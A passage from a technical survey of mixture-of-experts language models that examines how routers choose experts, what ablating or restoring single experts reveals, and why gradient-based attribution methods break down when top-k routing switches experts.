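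For a selected expert, the formula compares the expert's output $E_j(x)$ with the layer's current output. If moving the layer's output toward $E_j(x)$ would reduce the loss, training raises the expert's score. An unselected expert never runs, so training on this token doesn't show whether it would have done better. In the four-expert example, the third expert's score is 0.1 too low for selection, so it receives no signal, even if using it would have led to a perfect prediction.

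The derivative with respect to an unselected expert's score is not exactly zero in models such as OLMoE, whose weights come from a softmax over all the experts. Raising that score takes weight away from the selected experts, and the derivative is $-p_j \, \nabla_y C \cdot y$, where $p_j$ is the unselected expert's probability. This expression doesn't contain $E_j(x)$, so the router can learn from it whether to shrink the layer's output but not whether expert $j$ would have improved it. *VER* (2025), which introduces a mixture-of-experts model for robots, makes the same point about inactive experts.

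Load balancing doesn't supply the comparison either. For the usual extra term, with weight $\lambda$ and a batch of $T$ tokens, the derivative with respect to expert $i$'s score is

$$\frac{\lambda N}{T} \, p_i \Bigl(f_i - \sum_j p_j f_j\Bigr)$$

where $f_i$ is the expert's share of all selections in the batch. Training lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones. This can lead the router to try experts it would otherwise neglect, but the formula contains neither their outputs nor the loss they would have produced.

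The formulas show that the signal is missing for individual tokens, but not that its absence causes the gaps. A router uses the same weights for every token, so an expert that isn't selected for one token can still gain from running on similar ones. The signal is also missing on confident tokens, where Yoon and colleagues consider the router well aligned.

A direct test would train two models that are identical except that only one receives the missing signal, then compare their gaps. Methods for supplying this signal already exist. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) notes that typical training omits this part of the gradient to save computation, and proposes an approximation that still runs only some experts. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes DenseMixer, which uses the outputs of all experts during training and returns to top-k routing afterwards. *TradingMoE* (2026) samples a few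 inactive experts and estimates whether swapping one for the lowest-scoring selected expert would reduce the loss. If so, training raises the inactive expert's score relative to the selected expert's.

### Retraining one router

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a trained model could choose better experts if they changed only the router in its last layer, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. In about 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems, they looked for tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 90%. At each one, they compared the router's current set of experts with sampled alternatives. If the best alternative had a lower loss, they trained the router to prefer it.

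Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b on 90 problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, with 160 attempts per problem. For most numbers of attempts, the updated models were slightly more likely to produce at least one correct answer. Because the improvement was small, they present it as evidence that better routing is possible, not as a practical method. The confidence intervals account for randomness in the attempts but not for the choice of problems, so the intervals don't show that the gain would carry over to other competitions.

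The update also did little to close the gap it was meant to address. On text written by the original model, the standard set was the best one on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still below chance. The average probability it gave fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. These figures partly reflect a change in which tokens count as fragile, because the updated router also produces different alternatives. Across all three groups, the average probability of the realised token rose only from 89.6% to about 89.8%.

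The gain in correct answers may have come from the router adapting to mathematics rather than from comparing sets of experts, since the update used correct mathematics solutions and the tests were also in mathematics. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary prediction loss would show whether the comparison contributes to the gain.

Li found that the choice of training text can strongly affect results. He trained a small network to adjust the expert weights in OLMoE's last layer. After training on Wikipedia text, the network lowered the loss on new Wikipedia text by 0.152 but raised it by 0.017 on general web text. After training on both kinds of text, it lowered the loss on both, but by only 0.005 on web text.

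Li, Li and Zhou (2025) give stronger evidence that changing routers can improve answers in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They fitted the routing weights in DeepSeekMoE to each test question using its correct answer, which raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 66.6% to 80.0%. This is another gain in hindsight. Training the routers on 49,000 other examples instead raised accuracy to 70.0%, achieving a quarter of that gain. Adding an incentive to route each question like similar ones the model had answered correctly raised accuracy to 74.7%. Part of this improvement may come from practice on similar tasks, but the results show that a router can recover some of the hindsight gain without using the test answers.

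### Favoring experts whose removal increases the loss

Hu and colleagues wanted to reduce factual errors without training. They suspected that some experts, which they call dormant, hold rare facts but receive low router scores when those facts are needed. Their method measures each expert's importance by removing it, then changes the selection to favor the important experts.

For the first step, they ran each model on 1,000 tokens of web text and kept the 10% with the highest loss as hard tokens. For every hard token on which an expert ran, they removed the expert, shared its weight among the others in proportion to their weights, and measured the increase in loss. The average increase is the expert's impact. For the second step, they rescaled the impacts within each layer to values $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and selected experts by

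$$p_i + 0.1\,c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert $i$. They also gave more experts to some layers and fewer to others, while keeping the total nearly constant. To decide which layers should get more, they increased each layer's output by 10% and compared how much this raised the loss on hard and easy tokens.

The average impact scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B must be noisy, because 100 hard tokens with 8 selections each, spread over 128 experts, give each expert only about six tokens on average. More importantly, Hu and colleagues measured an expert's impact only on tokens where the router had already selected it. An expert that is valuable on those tokens may be useless on tokens where the router gives it a low score, so the measurements can't show that an expert is dormant. Showing that would require adding the expert on tokens where the router had left it out.

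The adjustment is also less selective than its purpose suggests, because it adds the same amount to a given expert for every token, easy or hard. Hu and colleagues call the factor of 0.1 conservative, but it allows an addition of up to 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that the router's average probability in Qwen3-30B-A3B falls by less than 1.5 points between the 5th and the 32nd expert. Differences in impact could therefore determine many of the experts in the set.

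| Average of six factuality scores | Standard | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.1 | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.6 | 35.5 |

The average gain is 3.1 points, but it depends heavily on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Two of that model's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 11.7 and 16.8 points, while its other four scores rose by an average of 1.0. Hu and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using a separate part of TruthfulQA, which may favor results on that test. TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts, is a more direct test of their hypothesis. Scores there rose by 1.2 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 3.7 in gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 0.4 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell in two of the three models, by 2.5 and 1.6 points.

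In Qwen3-30B-A3B, favoring high-impact experts without changing the number per layer produced about two thirds of the gain. Shuffling the impact values among the experts in each layer would be a useful control because it would keep the size of the adjustment the same. If the scores still rose, the experts' measured importance would not be the reason.

### Exchanging routers between two models

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced all of a model's routers at once. They fine-tuned two copies of OLMoE on the same data. One copy always used 8 experts. The other used a number drawn between 6 and 10 for each token and layer, averaging 8, so experts ranked 9th or 10th sometimes ran during training and received a signal they would not get in ordinary training. Both copies used 8 experts in the tests.

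They then exchanged the routers and left everything else in place. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks:

| | Routers trained with 8 experts | Routers trained with 6–10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model trained with 8 | 30.57 | 30.86 |
| Rest of the model trained with 6–10 | 31.29 | 31.41 |

Varying the number of experts raised the score by 0.84. The new routers account for 0.29 of this when placed in the old model, or 0.12 when measured in the new one. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rest of the model, whose experts had also trained on different tokens.

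The separate gains of 0.29 and 0.72 add up to more than the combined gain of 0.84, so the new routers help less when paired with the experts they trained with. They should help more there if, as Chai and colleagues conclude, the full gain requires routers and experts that have adapted to each other. But these differences are small. Five more correct answers on the 448-question GPQA, one of the nine benchmarks, would raise the average by about 0.12.

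Swapping the routers may also have changed relatively few selections. When Chai and colleagues compared the two complete models on the same text, 7.1% of the selected experts differed, or about 0.6 of the 8 experts per set. A small effect from swapping such similar routers doesn't show that routing matters little in general.

### Comparing the three interventions

| | Yoon and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Chai and colleagues |
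|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the expert set for one token in one layer | the selection rule for every token | every router |
| How the new experts are chosen | random draws, ranked using the correct next token | router scores plus impact measured on other text | a router trained with a varying number of experts |
| What the study measures | the probability of one token | benchmark scores | benchmark scores |

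The sampled sets in Yoon and colleagues' study give the clearest causal evidence, especially in the last layer, where the change can't affect any later router's choices. The other two interventions change many layers at once, so their benchmark scores combine the effect of the new selections with the effect of changed inputs to later layers. But neither method needs the correct answer to a test question to route it, so a model could achieve these gains in use.

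This difference helps explain why the token-level effects look so large compared with the benchmark gains. A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence by learning a selection rule from one group of problems, applying it in a single layer on other problems, and letting the model write complete answers. The baseline would be a random rule that switches the same number of experts.

None of the three interventions tests whether editing the text affects the output by changing which experts are selected, because, unlike the crossed runs described earlier, they don't take the new expert sets from an edited text.

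## Removing or restoring the output of one expert

Exchanging whole expert sets doesn't show what any single expert contributes. Ablating one expert and measuring how much worse the prediction becomes does show this, but it takes an extra run for every expert and token. Routing records take far less computation to collect, and engineers already use them for pruning (permanently deleting experts to save memory). It is therefore useful to know whether the records predict the effect of ablation.

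### Four routing statistics

In the audit mentioned earlier, Engmann and colleagues found that four such statistics don't reliably predict which expert's removal will raise the loss more: how often an expert runs, its average routing weight when it runs, the average size of its activations, and how much its activations vary. They tested each statistic at five layers of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using Wikipedia text. At every token, they zeroed the output of the router-selected expert that the statistic ranked highest and recorded how much the loss rose. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked selected expert. If the statistic is useful, removing the high-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

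They report each result as Cohen's d, the average difference in harm between the two removals divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that removing the high-ranked expert did more harm at about 58% of tokens. All 60 values were below 0.23, and none met their criterion, which required two statistical tests to agree after a correction for the number of comparisons.

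Engmann and colleagues say that the signs of the effects are inconsistent across layers, as one would expect if the true effects were zero. That isn't true of activation size, whose d was positive in 14 of 15 combinations and averaged 0.065. If the combinations were independent and there were no real effect, 14 or more positive values would occur about once in 2,000 tries. A weak relationship therefore seems likely, but with a d of 0.065, activation size would identify the expert whose removal does more harm only about 53% of the time.

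To check that their method could detect an effect, they also ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them at the token being tested. In OLMoE's last layer, d was 0.231 (t-test, p = 0.0013), the only result they count as significant. But the Wilcoxon test, their second test, gave p = 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed a nearly equal effect in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer (d = 0.222) because it failed the same test, so the two results should be treated the same way.

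The routing weight predicts surprisingly little, given that the layer multiplies the expert's output by it. In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger average weights changed the hidden state more (correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 at the five layers), but the size of that change was only loosely related to its effect on the logits (0.08 to 0.39). Evidently, a large contribution can point in a direction that hardly affects the next token.

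### Removing seven of eight experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several of OLMoE's eight selected experts at once, starting with those that had the largest weights. Each test covered one layer and 500 tokens. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats. A rise of 0.1 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 10%.

| Layer | One removed | Two removed | Seven removed |
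|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers up to layer 9, removing seven of the eight experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average. The last layer was much more sensitive, but the median increase there was still below 0.02 nats. A small share of tokens accounts for most of the average increase. For the worst-affected 5%, the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 14.

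This redundancy exists only while the other layers are intact. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) dropped the six experts with the smallest weights for each token in every layer of a version of OLMoE, leaving only two. Perplexity rose from 10.9 to 55.7, a loss increase of 1.6 nats per token. Engmann and colleagues had instead removed the experts with the largest weights.

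### What the audit leaves open about pruning

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed because the early layers are so redundant that almost any method of choosing experts looks harmless, not because the methods find dispensable experts. They acknowledge that their tests cover one expert at one token, while pruning removes many experts everywhere and usually includes further training to repair the damage.

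Removing an expert at one token also differs from deleting it from the model, because the average effect of deletion depends on how often the expert runs. Suppose expert A runs on 20% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 0.01 nats each time, while expert B runs on 1% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 0.03. B matters more at a token where both run, but deleting A raises the average loss by 0.002 nats per token and deleting B raises it by only 0.0003. An engineer choosing between them would be right to delete B, the less frequently used expert, even though frequency is a misleading guide to importance at that token.

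Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of experts matters more in some models than in others. They disabled a quarter of the experts in every layer, either those with the lowest activation scores or a random selection, and let the router choose from the rest. In OLMoE, disabling the lowest-scoring experts gave a perplexity of 23.6, higher than the 18.3 to 18.6 from three random selections. In Granite-3.1-3B, an IBM model that selects 8 of 40 experts, disabling the lowest-scoring experts gave a perplexity of 12.9, while random selections gave 20.8, 24.8 and 746. Engmann and colleagues' explanation fits OLMoE, which they tested, but not Granite.

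A model can depend heavily on a few of its experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experts among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Skipping these three lowered accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 88.0% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Skipping three random experts in the same layers left accuracy at 88.0%.

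These super experts act mainly on the first token of a text. They produce extremely large values there, which stay in the residual stream and cause later tokens to direct much of their attention to the first one. Without the super experts, that attention fell by roughly 90%. Li, Zhang and colleagues had singled out two of the three, expert 68 in layer 1 and expert 92 in layer 2, for their influence on later routers. Since that analysis used passages of only 32 tokens, the first token may account for much of this influence.

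The audit could easily have missed super experts because it measured the loss only at the token where it removed the expert, while a super expert's effect appears at all the tokens that follow. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the audit tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, but the super experts are in layers 3 and 4. Pruning by frequency can delete super experts, as Aleksandrov and colleagues found, because an expert can be essential for the first token and still run rarely.

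### Groups of experts

Routing records are more useful for predicting which kind of text a model will handle worse without certain experts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that selects 8 of 128 experts. They used its routing records to pick the 16 experts most associated with each of six kinds of text: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They wrote down their predictions first, then blocked each group and let the router choose other experts.

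For five of the six groups, blocking the group raised the loss on its own kind of text more than blocking random groups of the same size did. Blocking the Arabic group raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats, while the upper limit of the range for random groups was 0.64. Part of this difference arises simply because blocking experts that run often on Arabic changes more of the computation on Arabic.

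The damage was rarely confined to one kind of text. Salomone and colleagues required the largest side effect to be at most a third of the main effect. Under the stricter of their two statistical rules, only the Arabic group met this requirement. Blocking the Spanish group, for example, raised the loss by 1.29 nats on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic.

This method may understate how specialised the experts are, because it appears to block the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, and expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in the next. Choosing 16 experts separately in each layer would be a better test.

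### Three ways to remove an expert

Different methods of removing an expert can give opposite results. Engmann and colleagues set the expert's output to zero, Salomone and colleagues let the router choose a replacement, and other studies renormalise the remaining weights to sum to one.

In the earlier four-expert layer, the router selects the first two experts with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose that the first expert returns 4, the second returns 1 and the third, which is next in line, returns −2. This is what happens when a researcher removes the second expert:

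| Method | Weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.62 and 0.38 | 2.87 | |
| Set its output to zero | 0.62 | 2.49 | −0.38 |
| Renormalise the remaining weight | 1 | 4.00 | +1.13 |
| Let the router choose a replacement | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.87 | −0.99 |

Setting the output of expert $i$ to zero changes the layer's output by $-g_i E_i(x)$, which is simply the contribution that the expert was making. Renormalising changes it by

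$$g_i \bigl(R(x) - E_i(x)\bigr)$$

where $R(x)$ is the weighted average of the other selected experts' outputs. Here that is 0.38 × (4 − 1), or about 1.13. The result depends on how the expert differs from the others, so an expert that agrees with them appears to do nothing, however large its contribution.

Letting the router choose a replacement measures how the model would perform without the expert, which is what matters for pruning. But it can hide a contribution that another expert can replace. If the third expert also returned 1, replacing the second expert would change the output by only +0.07, even though the second expert contributed 0.38. Setting an expert's output to zero is therefore better for measuring what that expert does in the ordinary run.

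Cheng and colleagues compared these methods on full models. Each time, they disabled the same half of the experts, chosen by activation scores, and measured perplexity. They tested replacement both with the model's usual rule for weights and with the raw probabilities that the router gave the experts before any were disabled.

| Model | Intact | Output set to zero | Remaining weights renormalised | Replacement, usual rule | Replacement, raw probabilities |
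|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73.3 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

With the same experts removed, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a perplexity of 17.2 when the remaining experts' weights were left unchanged and 258,622 when they were renormalised. This is because DeepSeek-V2-Lite, like OLMoE, was trained without renormalising the selected experts' weights, so renormalising after the removal makes the layer's output much larger, relative to the residual stream, than it ever was in training. Granite and Qwen3 were trained with renormalisation, so using the raw probabilities makes the output too small. In all five models, the method that differed from the one used in training did the most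 damage.

Changing the scale of the experts' combined output can raise a model's perplexity even when no expert is removed. When Cheng and colleagues let OLMoE use 16 experts per token instead of 8, its perplexity was 10.8. Renormalising the weights of those 16 experts raised it to 88.8.

Scale also seems to explain why replacement with the usual rule did worse than zeroing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Disabling experts before the softmax raises the probabilities of all the others. When Cheng and colleagues allowed replacements but kept the original probabilities, perplexity fell from 45.2 to 16.6, slightly better than with no replacements.

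After removing an expert, a researcher can keep the total weight unchanged by dividing that expert's weight among the remaining selected experts, as in *Awakening Dormant Experts*.

### Restoring one expert's contribution

Ablation tests whether a working model needs an expert. The opposite approach is to damage the model's processing of a prompt and test whether restoring one expert's original contribution repairs the prediction. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simple facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mixtral. One prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the true answer and "Milan" as a false one. The paper measures the logit difference between the two answers.

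The test has four steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the output of every expert layer at the last token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, here the name of the road. The model's preference for the true answer weakens.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one layer's output at the last token with the saved one. The rise in the logit difference is the layer's rescue.
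4. Repeat the noisy run again, but restore the contribution of only one expert in that layer.

An expert's contribution $c_e$ is its output multiplied by its routing weight, or zero if the router didn't select it. In the fourth step, Lu and colleagues add

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noisy})$$

to the layer's output. They leave the other experts' contributions as they were in the noisy run, with no replacements or renormalisation. This is what they mean by fixed routing, but the step can still undo an expert switch. If the noise made the router drop the expert, $\delta_e$ is the expert's whole clean contribution. If the router selected it both times, $\delta_e$ is only the change in what it contributed.

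For each model, Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test them. The expert had to run on at least half of the first 128, so that the choice wouldn't depend on a few lucky cases. In Qwen3, they chose layer 44 and its expert 69. On the test facts, restoring the layer raised the logit difference by 0.901, and restoring the expert alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much.

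The noise had lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average. The layer recovered about 16% of that drop and the expert about 8%, roughly half of the layer's effect. The expert's contribution made the true answer more probable for 67% of the facts, but never made it the model's top prediction.

Several controls support the claim that expert 69 has a special role:

- **Other active experts.** The expert's rescue was 0.400 higher than that of experts drawn at random from the others selected in the same layer.
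- **Matched weight.** Lu and colleagues compared it with the selected expert whose routing weight was closest. The rescues were 0.513 and 0.054, so a large weight doesn't explain the result.
- **Equal norm.** A longer vector can have more effect simply because of its length. When they shortened the longer of the two experts' vectors to match the other, the rescues were 0.239 and 0.051. The advantage fell from 0.459 to 0.188, so size explains more than half of it but not all.
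- **Shuffled facts.** Adding the expert's vector from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.032. The vector therefore carries something specific to the fact and doesn't just make any answer more likely.

The shuffled control is especially informative alongside the routing data. The router selected expert 69 for 116 of the 128 test facts, although an average expert in this model runs on about 6% of tokens. Its selection therefore gives almost no information about which fact the prompt concerns. The difference between facts is mainly in the expert's output, so a record of which experts ran would miss most of this information.

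In Mixtral, which selects two experts per token, Lu and colleagues chose expert 6 in layer 19. Its rescue was 0.099, compared with 0.457 for the layer, and it did worse than the other selected expert by 0.175. Restoring both experts' contributions from the clean run gave a rescue of 0.461. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the selected pair rather than from a single expert.

The two experts in the pair produced the layer's entire clean output, so restoring them is nearly the same as restoring the layer, and their success is less surprising than it sounds. The pair also beat the average of eight randomly chosen pairs by 0.303, but most of Mixtral's eight experts were inactive in both the clean and noisy runs and contribute nothing to a random pair. If the same two experts ran both times, the average alternative pair would contain only 22% of their combined contribution.

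A fairer comparison uses only experts that ran in at least one of the two runs. The noise changed the selected pair for 70 of the 128 facts, and for these the clean pair's rescue was 0.176 higher than the average for the other possible pairs. This is better evidence that the particular pair matters. Comparing these 70 facts with the other 58 would also help show how much of the damage came from switching experts and how much from corrupted input to the same experts.

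### Testing what an expert does

The studies above mostly measure how much an expert matters, but others test a claim about its function. In their small model with very simple experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak set the weights of one expert at a time to zero, choosing the one with the largest routing weight. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is among the largest effects they found, so the typical effect is smaller.

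They also blocked experts they had labelled by the words each one promotes. Blocking the expert for words about time made those words 34% less likely on relevant prompts. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. A label can therefore correctly describe what an expert would contribute without showing that the model uses that expert.

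Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested labels for 30 of OLMoE's experts without removing anything. For each label, a language model wrote prompts on which the expert should run and promote a certain word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room". Herbst and colleagues then multiplied the expert's contribution by the model's final matrix to calculate how much it added directly to the word's logit, and ranked the expert against the others in its layer.

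Although it is called causal attribution, this measure leaves out everything that later layers do with the expert's output. Two of the main results are also weak. The labelled expert was usually among the top eight contributors on its own prompts, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this mostly shows that the router selected it. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, but a router that used all experts equally would leave it out 87.5% of the time by chance. How often the expert ranked first is a better test of its label.

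Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for "driver experts", which have an unusually strong influence on the output. They changed an expert's router score by 1 and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The result depends on both the expert's influence and how close it was to being selected. In the four-expert layer, raising the third expert's score from 1.4 to 2.4 gets it selected with a weight of 0.60, while raising the fourth's from −1.0 to 0 changes nothing, however useful its output might be.

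They then multiplied the driver experts' scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8 and tested the models on school mathematics problems. Raising the scores increased Mixtral's accuracy from 80.1% to 82.1%, and lowering them reduced it to 75.2%. Accuracy in the other two models changed in the same directions. However, for each of the three models, the paper reports the same accuracy for boosting the driver experts as for boosting a separately chosen group of "domain experts", even though lowering the two groups' scores gave different results. One set of boosting results may be a mistake. The paper also reports no test with randomly chosen experts, so the gains could come from giving more weight to any experts that already had high scores.

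## Predicting the effect of a change with gradients

Running the model again for every change takes a lot of compute when there are many changes to compare. At a single token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 79,360 ways to replace one selected expert with an unselected one. Smaller components, such as neurons, are even more numerous. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a model without routed experts.

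Researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects of changes, then test only the changes that look important. The estimates work well if the output changes smoothly with the model's internal values, but the output can jump when the model switches experts.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a fast approximation to activation patching. Let $a$ be a component's value in one run, $a + \delta$ its value in another, and $M$ the output measure, such as a logit difference. Activation patching measures the true effect, $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. Attribution patching estimates it as

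$$\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

If the component is a single number that rises by 2, and the logit difference rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two ordinary runs give $a$ and $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

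The method assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole change. Nanda found this a decent approximation for small components, such as the output of one attention head, but a bad one for the whole residual stream. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. Syed, Rager and Conmy report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the method beat existing ones at finding the part of a network responsible for a task.

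Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter. They sort the components by estimated effect and run real interventions from the top of the list. This catches components with overestimated effects, but a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate may never reach the top. They identify two common causes of such misses:

- **Saturation.** An attention weight may be so close to 0 or 1 that a small change hardly moves it, although the full change would.
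- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total of +0.1. If the estimate of the second part is 10% too large, the total comes out as +0.01, ten times too small.

Routing is a third cause of error, because the gradient is computed with the currently selected experts and doesn't indicate when the router is close to selecting a different one. In the earlier two-expert example, this gave the estimate the wrong sign.

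Lasy and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to rank features by their effect on the margin by which an expert outscores the others, rather than on the model's output. Within one layer, this margin has no jumps, although its slope can change abruptly, so it is safer to estimate with a gradient than the output is.

### Second-order corrections

A gradient can also be wrong because the slope changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for this by adding a term for curvature:

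$$\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. If $M(a) = a^2$ and $a$ rises from 1 to 2, the true change is 3. The gradient alone gives 2, and the curvature term adds the remaining 1. The whole matrix would be far too large to compute, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass.

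A curvature correction has to use the curvature of the whole network from the component to the output. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the activation function alone made the estimates much worse.

For large changes, they divide the path into $K$ equal steps and add up the estimates for each step. Let $f(t)$ be the output after a fraction $t$ of the change. The multistep estimate is

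$$\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{f'(j/K)}{K} + \frac{f''(j/K)}{2K^2} \right]$$

Zhang and Wang assume that the second derivatives exist along the whole path and don't change too abruptly. If the third derivative never exceeds $B$ in size, the error is at most $B/(6K^2)$. Going from 5 steps to 20 would reduce this bound by a factor of 16.

They tested the method on models without routed experts. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and another is to complete facts. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

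| Model and task | Gradient only | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Using five steps removed most of the error for GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On facts in Gemma-2-9B, neither correction helped much. Gemma-2-9B has no experts to switch, so a large error in a mixture-of-experts model doesn't by itself show that expert switching caused it.

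Zhang and Wang also use curvature to decide which estimates to distrust. Their reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all estimates, including 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. About a third of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

This warning can fail near a border between experts, because curvature at the starting point also describes only the current expert set. In the two-expert example, both experts are linear, so the curvature term is zero and the score would indicate no problem.

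The smoothness assumption holds while the path stays within one region of the hidden-state space. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that a randomly moving hidden state eventually leaves its region, almost surely at a point where exactly two experts tie. The first switch therefore typically exchanges one expert for another. If the two experts affect the output differently, the output jumps, and an estimate that only adds up slopes and curvatures can't account for that jump, however many steps it uses.

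### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an older method that divides a model's output among the features of its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ to illustrate the problem it solves. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, which wrongly suggests that $x$ doesn't matter.

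Their solution is to average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. Feature $i$ receives

$$A_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and $x$ receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

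Completeness doesn't require second derivatives, and it allows kinks like the one at $x = 1$. But $F$ must be continuous everywhere, according to a footnote in the paper, and top-k routing violates this condition.

### Fixing the experts before attributing the output

Nguyen (2026) measured how badly completeness fails in OLMoE in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. Nguyen argues that an attribution has no clear meaning until the researcher specifies, among other things, what stays fixed along the path, including whether expert selection does.

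The model answered short factual questions, and the output was the logit of each token it generated. The baseline replaced the token embeddings with zeros. Nguyen computed the attributions in two ways. In one, the routers selected experts afresh at every point on the path. In the other, he imposed the expert sets from the real input at every point and let only their weights change. He then measured the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change they should explain, as a percentage of that change. These are the medians over 60 questions:

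| Points on the path | Experts selected afresh | Experts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With free selection, the error rose to 56% at 20 points before it fell. With fixed experts, it declined steadily from 50 points on, and at 200 points it was lower for 57 of the 60 questions. Expert switches therefore seem to cause much of the failure, but perhaps not all of it, since the error with fixed experts was still 17%. Pilots on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral also gave large, erratic errors with free selection. Fixing the experts changed these errors substantially but did not bring them close to zero.

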